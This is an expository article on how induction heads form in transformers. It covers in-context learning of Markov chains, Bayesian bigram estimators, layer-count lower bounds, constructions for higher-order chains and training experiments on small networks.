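# How induction heads form: solvable models and in-context learning of Markov chains

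## Induction heads, the Markov-chain task and what needs explaining

An induction head is a small circuit that forms inside transformers, the type of neural network behind most large language models. It continues patterns from earlier in the input. If A was followed by B and A occurs again, the circuit raises the predicted probability of B. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) first described induction heads, in very small models with two layers. The name alludes to inductive reasoning, since the circuit predicts what will follow A from what followed it before.

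Researchers study the circuit because it is one of the few mechanisms of in-context learning that they can describe in full. In-context learning means using information in the input sequence to improve predictions while the network's weights stay fixed. In-weights learning stores associations in the weights during training, so the network can use them without support from the context. A model can complete "Barack" with "Obama" from its weights alone, but it needs the context to supply the surname of a character invented for a new story.

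Language models acquire induction heads abruptly. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) located the change in a short window early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Theorists have since built much smaller models, and artificial data to train them on, to explain why the circuit forms and why it forms so suddenly.

### Tokens, attention and loss

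A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the transformer the standard architecture for such models. Inside a transformer, each position has its own vector, called the residual stream. This vector starts as an embedding of the token (a list of numbers that represents it), and every layer adds its output to the vector. Elhage and colleagues compare the residual stream to a communication channel, since later layers can use what earlier layers have added but the stream itself does no processing. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into one score per vocabulary item, and these scores determine the probabilities.

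Attention heads move information from one position to another. For each position $i$ a head computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix of trained weights. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at an earlier position $j$ gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

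$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Position $i$ "attends to" position $j$ when $a_{ij}$ is large. Queries and keys determine which positions information comes from, and values determine what information is passed on. The sums stop at $i$ because a model that predicts the next token must not have access to that token. Scores can also depend on the distance between two positions, so a head can, for instance, always attend one step back. Ordinary language models alternate attention layers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. Much of the small-model work leaves out the MLPs.

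Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_j p_j \log(p_j/q_j)$, is the extra loss from predicting $q$ when the tokens follow $p$. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, so it can also measure how close a trained network's predictions are to those of a simple rule.

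### How the circuit works

When a model predicts what follows the second A in an input of the form ... A B ... A, the useful position to attend to is that of B. But before the first attention layer, the vector at that position represents only B and perhaps its place in the sequence. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), the circuit needs two layers because B and the second A initially share no information that a query and a key could match on.

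A previous-token head in the first layer supplies the missing information. At every position, it attends one step back and adds a copy of the preceding token to the residual stream, so the vector at B also records that A came before it. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token, A, and its keys from the copied predecessors. The query matches the key at B, so the head attends there, and its value vector carries B into the prediction. Elhage and colleagues describe this as shifting the keys by one token, so that a search for A finds the token after it. When the current token had not occurred before, the heads in their models attended to a special marker at the start of the sequence and had no effect.

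None of this depends on what A and B are. Elhage and colleagues tested this on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together is no help, and the heads still attended to the right positions. Olsson and colleagues then defined an induction head as any head that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one (prefix matching) and raises the probability of the token it attends to (copying). They defined it by behaviour because the weights of large models are hard to analyse. The definition doesn't require the two-step circuit, and Elhage and colleagues mention a second way to build an induction head in models whose residual stream contains position embeddings.

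A repeated random sequence has only one sensible continuation, but in real text a token A may have occurred ten times, followed by B six times and by C four times. A head that attends evenly to all ten successors would output the proportions 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. This is a statistical induction head, and Markov chains provide a clean test of this version of the circuit.

### The Markov-chain task

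A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. A chain with $k$ states has a $k \times k$ transition matrix $P$, whose entry $P_{ij}$ is the probability that state $j$ follows state $i$, so each row sums to one. Suppose that state 1 leads to state 2 with probability 3/4 and back to itself with probability 1/4, while state 2 leads to each state with probability 1/2. In the long run, this chain spends 40% of its time in state 1 and 60% in state 2. These shares are its stationary distribution $\pi$, the distribution that another step leaves unchanged ($\pi P = \pi$).

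An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens, and an n-gram model predicts each token from the $n-1$ before it. A unigram model ignores the context and predicts tokens by how common they are, while a bigram model predicts the next token from the current one. A Markov chain is a bigram model used to generate sequences.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, built their training task from such chains. Every training sequence comes from a new chain, in three steps:

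1. Draw each row of the transition matrix independently from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability vectors. With all its parameters set to 1, the main case, every probability vector is equally likely.
2. Draw the first token from the stationary distribution of the resulting chain.
3. Run the chain to produce the rest of the sequence.

The network has to predict the next token at every position, and the loss is the average over positions, sequences and chains. Most studies use only two or three states. Because the transition matrix changes with every sequence, storing a particular transition in the weights is useless. The sequences share only the process that generates the chains, so the network can predict well only by estimating the current chain from the tokens seen so far. This removes much of the complexity of text, where many transitions hold across documents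 and in-weights learning helps immediately.

Two ways of estimating matter most. The in-context unigram predictor goes by how often each token has occurred in this sequence. The in-context bigram predictor goes by what has followed the current token in this sequence. Consider nine tokens over two states:

1 2 1 1 2 1 2 2 1

Token 2 makes up four of the nine tokens, so the unigram predictor gives it probability 4/9 and favours 1. The current token is 1, which has occurred four times before, followed by 2, 1, 2 and 2. This makes the raw bigram estimate for 2 equal to 3/4, so the bigram predictor favours 2. An induction head at the last position would attend to these four successors, at positions 2, 4, 5 and 7, and average them to get the bigram estimate.

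| Predictor | Probability of 1 | Probability of 2 | Loss if 1 comes | Loss if 2 comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| In-context unigram | 5/9 | 4/9 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| In-context bigram, raw | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1.39 | 0.29 |
| In-context bigram, smoothed | 2/6 | 4/6 | 1.10 | 0.41 |

The unigram predictor wrongly treats tokens as independent, but it still does better than uniform guessing. For the chain with the 40/60 stationary distribution, and a sequence long enough for the estimates to settle, uniform guessing has an average loss of 0.693, the unigram predictor 0.673 and the bigram predictor 0.641. A network can therefore lower its loss by counting tokens, without a previous-token head, but this leaves it well short of the best solution. Edelman and colleagues found that networks did this for a long stretch of training before the induction head appeared.

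### The best possible prediction

The last row of the table is what Bayesian statistics prescribes for the task. Let $i$ be the current token, $c_{ij}$ the number of times that $j$ has followed $i$ so far, and $N_i$ the sum of these counts. If the unknown row of the matrix were $p = (p_1, \dots, p_k)$, the observed successors of $i$ would have probability

$$p_1^{c_{i1}}\, p_2^{c_{i2}} \cdots p_k^{c_{ik}} .$$

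The uniform prior gives every $p$ the same density beforehand, so after the observations the density of $p$ is proportional to this product. That is again a Dirichlet distribution, with parameters $c_{ij}+1$, and its mean is

$$\mathbb{E}[P_{ij} \mid \text{sequence}] = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}.$$

Given the sequence so far, a prediction $q$ has expected cross-entropy $-\sum_j \mathbb{E}[P_{ij}]\log q_j$. The posterior mean, $q_j = \mathbb{E}[P_{ij}]$, minimizes this loss, so it is the right summary of the posterior.

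With two states one can check the result by hand. In the nine-token sequence, let $p$ be the probability that 2 follows 1. The observed successors of 1 have probability $p^3(1-p)$, and the posterior mean of $p$ is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p \cdot p^3(1-p)\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^3(1-p)\,dp} = \frac{1/30}{1/20} = \frac{2}{3},$$

which is the 4/6 of the formula. The estimate amounts to adding one imaginary observation of each possible successor, a device known as add-one or Laplace smoothing. It is also a weighted average of the raw frequency and the uniform guess, with weight $k/(N_i+k)$ on the guess. In the example that weight is one third. After a hundred observed successors it is about 2%, so predictions improve as the sequence gets longer, and Olsson and colleagues define in-context learning by just this fall in loss at later positions.

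Smoothing matters most when counts are low. In a blog post on the same work, Edelman and colleagues give an example with states 0, 1 and 2. The sequence ends in a 2, and the two earlier 2s were followed once by 0 and once by 1. The raw bigram estimate gives another 2 probability zero, so the loss would be infinite if a 2 came next. The smoothed estimate gives it probability 1/5. A statistical induction head by itself outputs the raw frequencies, so even a perfect one differs slightly from the best predictor, though the gap shrinks toward zero as the sequence gets longer.

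Edelman and colleagues point out that the formula treats the first token as uninformative, although in their task it comes from the stationary distribution and is weak evidence about the chain. A sequence that starts with 1 probably comes from a chain that spends much of its time in state 1. For the nine tokens above, including this evidence lowers the exact prediction for 2 from 0.667 to about 0.640, but the effect is negligible over long sequences. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) draw the opening tokens uniformly instead, which makes the formula exact.

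Other priors often give an estimate of the same form with different constants. If every Dirichlet parameter equals $\alpha$ instead of 1, the estimate becomes $(c_{ij}+\alpha)/(N_i + k\alpha)$. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) compares trained transformers with this estimate and with the true transition matrix. The data and the loss determine the optimal estimator, whatever the architecture. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) derives the same estimator in a study of Mamba, a sequence model with a different design from the transformer. It concludes that any network that reproduces the estimator on new sequences must be learning in context, since it has to get the counts from the input.

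### What "solvable" means

A model of this kind is solvable because it has few parameters, its best possible predictions are known, and its gradients can be worked out on paper. Edelman and colleagues' "minimal model", for example, has no softmax. It replaces the first attention layer with one weight for each distance back in the sequence, and the second with one $k \times k$ matrix for comparing tokens. With two states and sequences of 100 tokens, it has 104 parameters, which can be set to produce either unigram or bigram counts.

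The gradient is tractable because, in a two-state chain, the dependence between tokens $n$ steps apart shrinks as $\lambda^n$, where $\lambda = P_{11} + P_{22} - 1$ (for the 40/60 chain, $-1/4$). We can therefore write down the expected gradient for a given chain, then average it over all chains by integrating over the two free entries of the matrix. The result is the gradient of the population loss, which is the loss averaged over the whole data distribution. It gives the direction in which training moves from a given starting point, without the noise of any particular run.

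Knowing the optimum is useful even when the gradient can't be derived analytically, as for a full two-layer transformer. When the loss stops falling, comparing it with the unigram predictor's loss can show whether the network is stuck at that solution. Nobody knows the optimal predictor for English text. Even for Markov chains, the best prediction can lose its simple closed form when the prior changes, as it does in a second prior studied by D'Angelo and colleagues, where rows of the matrix resemble one another, as they plausibly do in language. The gradient calculations also require changes to the training setup. Edelman and colleagues simplified the network and replaced the cross-entropy with a different loss.

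Most of what researchers know about how induction heads form comes from studies that give up some realism for control. Some studies prove what a network can represent, either by constructing weights that implement the circuit or by showing that too small a network has none. These proofs leave open whether training would find such weights. Experiments that train networks on fresh chains show what training finds, but only for the sizes and settings tried. To explain the order and timing of the steps, theorists analyse gradient descent itself, usually in networks even simpler than those in the experiments and sometimes with the layers trained one after another. Other experimenters keep the architecture the same and vary the data, for example the number of distinct chains, to see whether the circuit appears sooner, later or not at all. Studies of real language models observe the phenomenon researchers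 want to explain, but provide the weakest evidence about its causes. Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small models and measured the damage, but relied mainly on correlations for their large models.

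## Proofs of what one and two attention layers can compute

Edelman and colleagues proved that a transformer with two attention layers, one head per layer and no MLPs can compute the in-context bigram predictor. Their proof is a short list of weights that implement it.

### The two-layer construction

With $k$ states, each position has a vector of $3k$ numbers, in three blocks of $k$. The embedding sets the first block to the one-hot vector $e_{x_i}$, which has a 1 in the entry for the current token $x_i$, and the other two blocks start at zero. The query also includes a vector that depends only on the distance between the two positions, which the first head uses to find the preceding token.

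| Weights | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance vector | all ones for one step back, zero otherwise | zero |
| Query matrix | zero | takes the current token from block 1, times $b$ |
| Key matrix | takes the token at position $j$, times $c$ | takes the predecessor of position $j$ from block 2 |
| Value matrix | copies the token at $j$ into block 2 | copies the token at $j$ into block 3 |

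In layer 1, the query consists only of the distance vector. For the preceding token, the dot product of this vector with $c\,e_{x_j}$ is $c$, whatever the token is, and at every other distance the score is 0. At position 9 with $c = 10$, the preceding token already gets 99.96% of the attention. As $c$ grows, the head becomes a previous-token head, which copies only the preceding token, and the vector at position $i$ approaches $(e_{x_i},\, e_{x_{i-1}},\, 0)$.

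In layer 2, the score between the last position $t$ and a position $j$ is $b$ if $x_{j-1} = x_t$ and 0 otherwise. When $b$ is very large, the head spreads its attention evenly over the matching positions and ignores the rest. The values copy the tokens found there into block 3, so block 3 ends up with their relative frequencies. The final matrix outputs block 3 and discards the other two. (Edelman and colleagues use one constant for both layers, but it helps to keep $b$ and $c$ apart.)

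For the nine-token example from the previous section, the second layer has this to work with:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token (block 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Predecessor (block 2) | – | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Score from position 9 | 0 | $b$ | 0 | $b$ | $b$ | 0 | $b$ | 0 | 0 |

The four matches hold 2, 1, 2 and 2, so the output is (1/4, 3/4), the raw bigram estimate.

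The first position has no predecessor, and the table leaves its second block empty, as Edelman and colleagues' softmax-free minimal model does. But softmax weights must sum to one, so a real head at position 1 can only attend to itself, and it copies the 1 there as its own predecessor. This adds a spurious fifth match and changes the estimate from 3/4 to 3/5. A marker at the start of the sequence prevents the error, and in long sequences one extra count barely changes the estimate.

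The output is also a set of probabilities, whereas a normal transformer applies a softmax to its final scores. A softmax applied to (1/4, 3/4) would give token 2 a probability of only 0.62 instead of 3/4. Edelman and colleagues note that rescaling the output linearly approximates the logarithms that the softmax needs, and that in practice the loss can come close to the Bayesian optimum.

### Soft matching mixes context lengths

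So far $b$ was practically infinite. Suppose instead that it is an ordinary number, while layer 1 still works perfectly. Before normalization, each of the four matches has weight $e^b$ and each of the other five positions has weight 1. One of those five, position 8, holds a 2. The predicted probability of 2 is therefore

$$\frac{3e^b + 1}{4e^b + 5}.$$

At $b = 0$ this is 4/9, the unigram estimate, because the head attends to all nine tokens equally. At $b = 2$ it is about 0.67, and as $b$ grows it tends to 3/4. With $\gamma = e^b - 1$, the same expression is a weighted average of the two estimates:

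$$\frac{3\gamma + 4}{4\gamma + 9} = \frac{4\gamma}{4\gamma+9}\cdot\frac{3}{4} \;+\; \frac{9}{4\gamma+9}\cdot\frac{4}{9}.$$

At $b = 2$, the bigram estimate gets 74% of the weight and the unigram estimate 26%. Their weighted average, 0.67, is close to the Bayesian answer of 2/3, partly by luck. Laplace smoothing pulls the estimate toward 1/2 and soft matching pulls it toward 4/9, so the value of $b$ that gives the Bayesian answer varies from sequence to sequence.

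D'Angelo and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem about chains of any order. In a chain of order $r$, the next token depends on the last $r$ tokens, so the chains discussed up to now have order 1. Their construction is a concatenating transformer, which places layer outputs side by side instead of adding them. It has $r$ heads in the first layer, which copy the $r$ preceding tokens, and one head in the second. Let $o_j$ be the number of places at which the $r$ tokens before position $j$ agree with the last $r$ tokens of the input. The network then predicts token $a$ with probability

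$$\hat q(a) = \frac{\sum_{j:\, x_j = a} e^{b\, o_j}}{\sum_j e^{b\, o_j}}.$$

The sums exclude positions without a full context, so in the nine-token example they would omit position 1 and the denominator would be $4e^b + 4$. The theorem also allows a different strength for each of the $r$ places.

Partial matches matter more as $r$ grows. With $r = 2$, the nine-token example ends in the context 2 1, which occurred before only at positions 2–3 and 5–6. One occurrence was followed by a 1 and the other by a 2, so hard matching uses only two observations. Soft matching also gives some weight to positions where only one of the two tokens matches.

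Builders of n-gram language models faced the same problem, since long contexts are informative but rare. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, from 1980, averages the predictions of the unigram model, the bigram model and so on up to the longest context, with weights that are the same for all inputs. The estimator above can be rearranged into such an average. Since $e^{b\,o_j} = (1+\gamma)^{o_j}$, expanding the power gives one term for no context, a term $\gamma$ for each single place that agrees, $\gamma^2$ for each pair that agrees, and so on. Unlike in Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, the weights depend on how many matches the sequence contains, and places can match with gaps between them, for example when the token two steps back agrees but the last one doesn't. If the full context has never occurred, the longest-context term is zero and the prediction comes from the shorter contexts, without the explicit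 rule that Katz back-off, another classical technique, needs for this case.

A start-of-sequence marker adds a second kind of smoothing. D'Angelo and colleagues represent the marker by a vector with $1/k$ in every entry, so attention to it adds the same amount to each token's count. In the two-state example, let the marker have weight $2e^b$. For large $b$, the probability of 2 becomes $(3e^b + e^b)/(4e^b + 2e^b) = 4/6$, which is the Laplace estimate. The circuit can therefore compute both the smoothed and the raw predictor.

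Trained networks seem to use both mechanisms. D'Angelo and colleagues used chains of order 2 over five symbols and scored only the prediction after the last token. They compared their hand-set construction with a concatenating transformer trained from scratch and a standard two-layer transformer, which has MLPs and layer normalization. When the rows of the transition table were independent and no marker was present, the construction with $b = 100$ behaved like raw counting and did badly on short sequences. Adjusting $b$ to the sequence length brought it close to the Bayesian optimum, and the trained networks came close too. With a marker, the construction was nearly optimal even at $b = 100$.

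In their second prior, contexts that end in the same token have similar successors, so partial matches help predict the next token. The construction with two trained numbers performed as well as the fully trained networks there, and all of them beat add-constant smoothing. The attention patterns also agreed: first-layer heads copied the tokens one and two steps back, and the second layer attended to full and partial matches, with more weight on agreement in the most recent token. This is better evidence than the loss alone, because different circuits can reach the same loss. But the theorem doesn't determine which strengths are best, and D'Angelo and colleagues leave this open for both priors.

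### Why one layer has to be very large

The usual circuit needs two layers, but this doesn't rule out a different solution with only one. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) shows that any one-layer solution must be very large for long sequences. In the paper's version of the task, the network must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. A one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $d$ and $p$ bits of precision can do this for every sequence of length $T$ only if $hdp$ grows at least in proportion to $T$.

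The proof turns the network into a way of sending messages. Alice has $n$ bits, $f_1, \dots, f_n$, and Bob has an index $i^*$. Alice may send Bob one message, after which he has to name $f_{i^*}$. She doesn't know which bit he needs, so the message must determine all of them and can't be shorter than $n$ bits. Now let the two of them build a sequence of length $T = 2n+1$,

$$e_1\, f_1\, e_2\, f_2 \cdots e_n\, f_n\; ?$$

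where Bob sets $e_i$ to "?" if $i = i^*$ and to 0 otherwise. If Alice's bits are 0, 1, 1, 0 and Bob's index is 3, they get 0 0 0 1 ? 1 0 0 ?. The final "?" has occurred once before, and the token after it was Alice's third bit. A network that solves the induction task on this sequence tells Bob his answer.

In a single layer, the output of a head at the last position is

$$\frac{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j)\, v_j}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j)} .$$

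The query $q$ comes from the final "?", which both players know. Each $k_j$ and $v_j$ depends only on position $j$ and the token there, so both sums split into Alice's terms and Bob's terms. For each head, Alice adds up her terms and sends Bob one vector of $d$ numbers and one total weight, which takes about $C\,hdp$ bits in all for some constant $C$. Bob adds his own terms and finishes the computation. Alice's message must be at least $n$ bits long, so $C\,hdp \ge n$, which gives $hdp \ge (T-1)/(2C)$. Adding an MLP after the attention layer doesn't change this bound, because Bob can compute the MLP himself.

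The argument fails with two layers. The first layer writes each token's predecessor into its vector, so the second layer's weight on Alice's third bit depends on whether Bob put a "?" in front of it. Alice therefore can't add up her terms in advance. Sanford and colleagues note that two layers need only a constant number of heads and dimensions, with precision that grows like $\log T$, so the gap in size between one-layer and two-layer models is exponential.

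The bound also holds for the Markov-chain task in its strict form, because the raw bigram predictor also puts all its probability on $f_{i^*}$ in these sequences. But it applies only to networks that are right on every input, and it is weak for short sequences. For $T = 100$, it only requires $hdp$ to be at least about $50/C$, where $C$ is more than 1, and a single head with 16 dimensions and 32-bit numbers already gives $hdp = 512$. So the theorem can't by itself explain why one-layer networks fail in training on sequences of that length, as they did for Edelman and colleagues.

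This proof needs limited precision. Kozachinskiy (2024) points out in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* that an attention layer with infinite precision can pack the whole input into one number, and a big enough MLP can then compute anything from it. He therefore limits the size of the output MLP instead of the precision, and obtains a lower bound for the composition of two functions. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) extends this approach to any yes-or-no function. It divides the input between two parties and finds the largest number of one party's inputs for which the other party can produce every possible combination of answers. A one-layer transformer's size, counting dimension, heads and output MLP, must be at least some power of this number. For Sanford and colleagues' sequences the number is $n$, since Alice's bits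 can produce any pattern of answers to Bob's $n$ possible questions.

A more recent result holds even with unlimited precision and dimension. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) considers one attention layer without an MLP on a harder task, in which the network has to repeat the induction lookup several times, starting each lookup from the token it found last. A layer with $k$ heads can't do $k+1$ lookups. The ordinary induction task has a single lookup, so this result complements the earlier bound. The paper also shows that a single layer with $2^n$ heads can compute any yes-or-no function of $n$ bits.

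### Longer contexts with fewer heads

For a chain of order $r$, D'Angelo and colleagues' construction uses a separate first-layer head for each of the last $r$ tokens. Early experiments suggested that networks need this many heads. Edelman and colleagues found that networks with three heads per layer learned chains of order 2, while single-head networks never did better than the bigram predictor. But in *Transformers on Markov Data*, Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) trained standard transformers for longer, and single-head networks learned chains of order 4 with two layers and order 8, the highest they tried, with three. They then looked for constructions that could explain this result.

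Extra layers can replace extra heads. If the first layer adds the preceding token to each position's vector, the second can add the vector from two steps back, which already covers two tokens. The third adds the vector from four steps back, so the window doubles with every layer. Gathering the context therefore takes about $\log_2 r$ layers, and a final layer matches it. Rajaraman and colleagues give the total as $\log_2(r+1)$, rounded up. This seems to leave out the matching layer, since for $r = 1$ the formula gives only one layer.

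They also proved a limit for attention-only networks in which attention in every layer before the last depends only on position, as it nearly does in a trained two-layer network for order 1. If layer $\ell$ has $H_\ell$ heads and the product of $(H_\ell + 1)$ over those earlier layers is at most $r - 2$, the last layer can't attend most strongly to exactly the full matches for a chain of order $r$. With one head per layer, this rules out order 4 for two layers and order 6 for three. Standard transformers exceeded both limits in training, so they must use something besides position-based attention.

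Rajaraman and colleagues compress the whole context into one vector of $k$ numbers. A single head attends to the last $r$ tokens with weights proportional to 1, 2, 4 and so on, from newest to oldest. Every whole number has only one binary representation, so two contexts give the same vector only if they are identical. In the nine-token example with $r = 2$, the sequence ends in 2 1. The last token adds 1 to the entry for state 1 and the one before it adds 2 to the entry for state 2, which gives (1, 2). The contexts before positions 4 and 7 are also 2 1, so they give the same vector.

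A plain dot product fails to find these matches because it gives 5 for the two true matches but 6 for position 9, whose preceding tokens, 2 2, have the vector (0, 3). Layer normalization, which rescales a vector by its mean and standard deviation, fixes this. With a suitable embedding, it divides each vector by its length, so the dot product becomes the cosine of the angle between the two context vectors, which is 1 for a full match and 0.89 for position 9. The full construction has three layers with one head each. The first summarizes the $r$ tokens up to and including the current one, the second summarizes the $r$ tokens before it, and the third compares the first summary at the last position with the second summary at every other position.

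Ekbote, Makkuva and colleagues (2025), in *What One Cannot, Two Can*, removed one of the three layers. Since neither summary depends on the other, two heads in the first layer can compute both at once. Their main theorem then manages with one head in each of two layers. The first-layer head computes only the summary of the preceding tokens,

$$V_i = 3\,e_{x_{i-1}} + 9\,e_{x_{i-2}} + \dots + 3^r e_{x_{i-r}},$$

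up to a constant factor, now with powers of three. An MLP between the layers rebuilds the other summary, $U_i$, which includes the current token and leaves out the oldest one:

$$U_i = V_i - 3^r e_{x_{i-r}} + e_{x_i}.$$

To do so, the MLP must identify the oldest token. That token accounts for more than two thirds of the total weight in $V_i$, so the MLP can detect it with a threshold built from ReLU units, which set negative numbers to zero. In the example, $V_9$ is (0, 12). Subtracting the oldest token leaves (0, 3), and adding the current one gives $U_9 = (1, 3)$. At position 4, $V_4$ is (3, 9), which points in the same direction, so the two match after normalization.

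| Layers | Heads in layer 1 | Needed besides attention | Embedding dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $r$ | nothing | $(r+2)k + r + 1$ |
| about $\log_2 r$ | 1 | nothing | up to $2r(k+1) + k$ |
| 3 | 1 | normalization, MLPs | proportional to $k$ |
| 2 | 2 | normalization, MLPs | $6k + 3$ |
| 2 | 1 | normalization, an MLP that rebuilds $U_i$ | $6k + 3$ |

Two layers are the minimum depth. Rajaraman and colleagues showed that a single layer, even with normalization and an MLP, can't accurately compute the order-3 predictor unless the number of heads or the embedding dimension grows almost in proportion to the sequence length.

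In the last three rows, the embedding doesn't grow with $r$, but the required precision does. Both groups state that about $\log T + r$ bits per parameter are enough. The precision must grow because different contexts can have almost the same direction. For example, with eight tokens over two states and weights from 1 to 128, a context of eight 1s gives (255, 0), and changing only the newest token gives (254, 1). The cosine between them is 0.999992, so the network would have to multiply its scores by about 129,000 before a true match got even $e$ times the weight of this near miss. The theorem still holds, but it seems doubtful that networks trained on order 8 use this exact code.

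### From existence to training

Ekbote and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the weights, and their analysis of training covers only order 1. They did train a two-layer, single-head network on chains of order 3. Its first-layer attention was confined to the three preceding positions and increased from the nearest to the farthest, much as in the construction. This supports the attention half of the design, but it doesn't show that the MLP rebuilds the second summary as in the proof.

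Failed training runs don't prove impossibility either. Edelman and colleagues' single-head networks got stuck on order-2 chains, but the limit for attention-only networks with one head in each of two layers applies only from order 4 up. No theorem discussed here explains the failure, so the cause could be the architecture, the training or both.

In the two-layer construction for order 1, once the previous-token head works, the unigram and bigram predictors are the same circuit at different values of $b$. Raising $b$ moves the prediction smoothly from unigram to bigram. These proofs do not explain why a network would stay near the unigram predictor for most of its training and then change abruptly.

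## Training experiments on fresh Markov chains

Edelman and colleagues trained very small transformers, which stayed near the unigram predictor for a long time and then changed abruptly. The networks had two attention layers with one head each, 16-dimensional embeddings and no MLPs. The main runs used sequences of 100 tokens, each generated by a new chain with two or three states drawn from the uniform Dirichlet prior. Each run took less than ten minutes on one modest graphics card.

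### From uniform to unigram to bigram predictions

To find out what a network was doing at a given moment, Edelman and colleagues compared its prediction after the last token with those of the uniform, in-context unigram and in-context bigram predictors. They measured the distance by the KL divergence of the network's output from the simple predictor's. The comparison needs many test sequences, because two predictors can agree on a single one. For example, one of their inputs is

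0 1 2 1 0 2 2 0 0 0 1 2 1 1 2

Each state occurs five times, so on this input the unigram and uniform predictions are the same.

They also measured the test loss as a KL divergence, this time from the true row of the transition matrix, which removes the part of the cross-entropy that no predictor can avoid. For two states, we can calculate each predictor's expected loss. Averaged over all chains, the unavoidable part is 0.481. Uniform guessing has a cross-entropy of $\ln 2 = 0.693$, which leaves a loss of 0.212. With exact token frequencies, the cross-entropy is the entropy of the stationary distribution, 0.564 on average, which leaves 0.083. The bigram predictor would reach zero if it knew the transition probabilities, and estimating them from 100 tokens adds about 0.01 to its loss. A network that only counts tokens therefore achieves about 60% of the possible improvement over uniform guessing.

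The networks passed through these levels in order during training. They started with uniform predictions, and their loss quickly fell to that of the unigram predictor. The loss then hardly improved for most of the run, and the KL divergence from the unigram predictor stayed close to zero. In the three-state run, the induction head began to form after about 92,000 sequences. The loss fell again, and the network's predictions moved away from the unigram predictor and towards the bigram predictor. The circuit was in place by 121,000 sequences, so the phase change took up to 30,000 sequences, which was short compared with the plateau. Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same stages, but the length of the plateau varied.

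The reported sequence counts may be too low. With 64 sequences per update, 125,000 sequences make only about 2,000 updates. The optimizer, AdamW, typically changes a weight by no more than the learning rate at each update. At the stated rate of 0.00003, few weights would move by more than 0.06 in total, which seems too little to produce a sharp attention pattern. The counts may refer to updates instead of sequences, which wouldn't affect comparisons between runs.

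The attention maps changed along with the predictions. At the start, each head spread its attention evenly over the sequence. By the end, every position in the first layer attended to the one before it. In the second layer, the final 2 of the input above attended to the tokens that had followed earlier 2s (1, 2, 0 and 1). This is the circuit from the two-layer construction, and it is better evidence for an induction head than the predictions alone. But we can't tell from the maps which layer learned its part first. Edelman and colleagues note in their preprint that the second layer's attention depends on what the first layer passes on, so it can look wrong even when the second layer's own weights are nearly finished.

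One-layer networks never reached the second drop. Edelman and colleagues trained them on about eight times as many sequences, with and without MLPs and with two kinds of position encoding, but the networks' loss stayed near the unigram level. Two-layer networks with MLPs went through the usual stages, though their curves were slightly noisier.

### Removing the unigram signal

A network could need the unigram solution as a step towards the induction head, or the unigram solution could hold it back. To find out, Edelman and colleagues changed the training data. They used two special kinds of chain:

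| | Doubly stochastic chain | Unigram-only chain |
|---|---|---|
| Example with three states | rows (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) | all three rows (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
| Defining property | columns also sum to one | all rows are equal |
| Long-run frequencies | 1/3 for every state | 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 |
| Value of counting tokens | none, same as uniform guessing | optimal with enough data |
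| Value of knowing the current token | high | none |

The preprint describes a first version with two states and a continuous range of distributions between these extremes. Edelman and colleagues scored all the networks on the original distribution, in which every transition matrix is equally likely. Networks trained on data with little unigram signal learned faster and without a long plateau.

This comparison has a weakness, because a change that weakens the unigram signal also increases the benefit of an induction head. The bigram predictor can improve on the unigram predictor by at most 0.083 in the original two-state task, and by at most 0.193 if all chains are doubly stochastic. The networks might have learned faster simply because the possible improvement was more than twice as large.

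The NeurIPS version of the paper has a better design. Edelman and colleagues trained one group of networks only on doubly stochastic three-state chains and another on a mix in which 25% of the sequences came from unigram-only chains. They compared the groups after equal numbers of doubly stochastic sequences, so both had seen the same amount of data on which an induction head helps. The mixed group took longer to converge, even though it had seen a third more sequences in total. In a blog post, they report the same result for four states, with ten seeds and the same doubly stochastic sequences in both groups.

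Networks trained only on doubly stochastic chains had a single drop in loss, with no unigram plateau before it. Their attention maps showed an induction head, and they predicted well on the original distribution too. The unigram stage is therefore not necessary. The later study *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* remarks that Edelman and colleagues' work doesn't explore robustness to changes in the prior. These tests do cover one such change, though not systematically.

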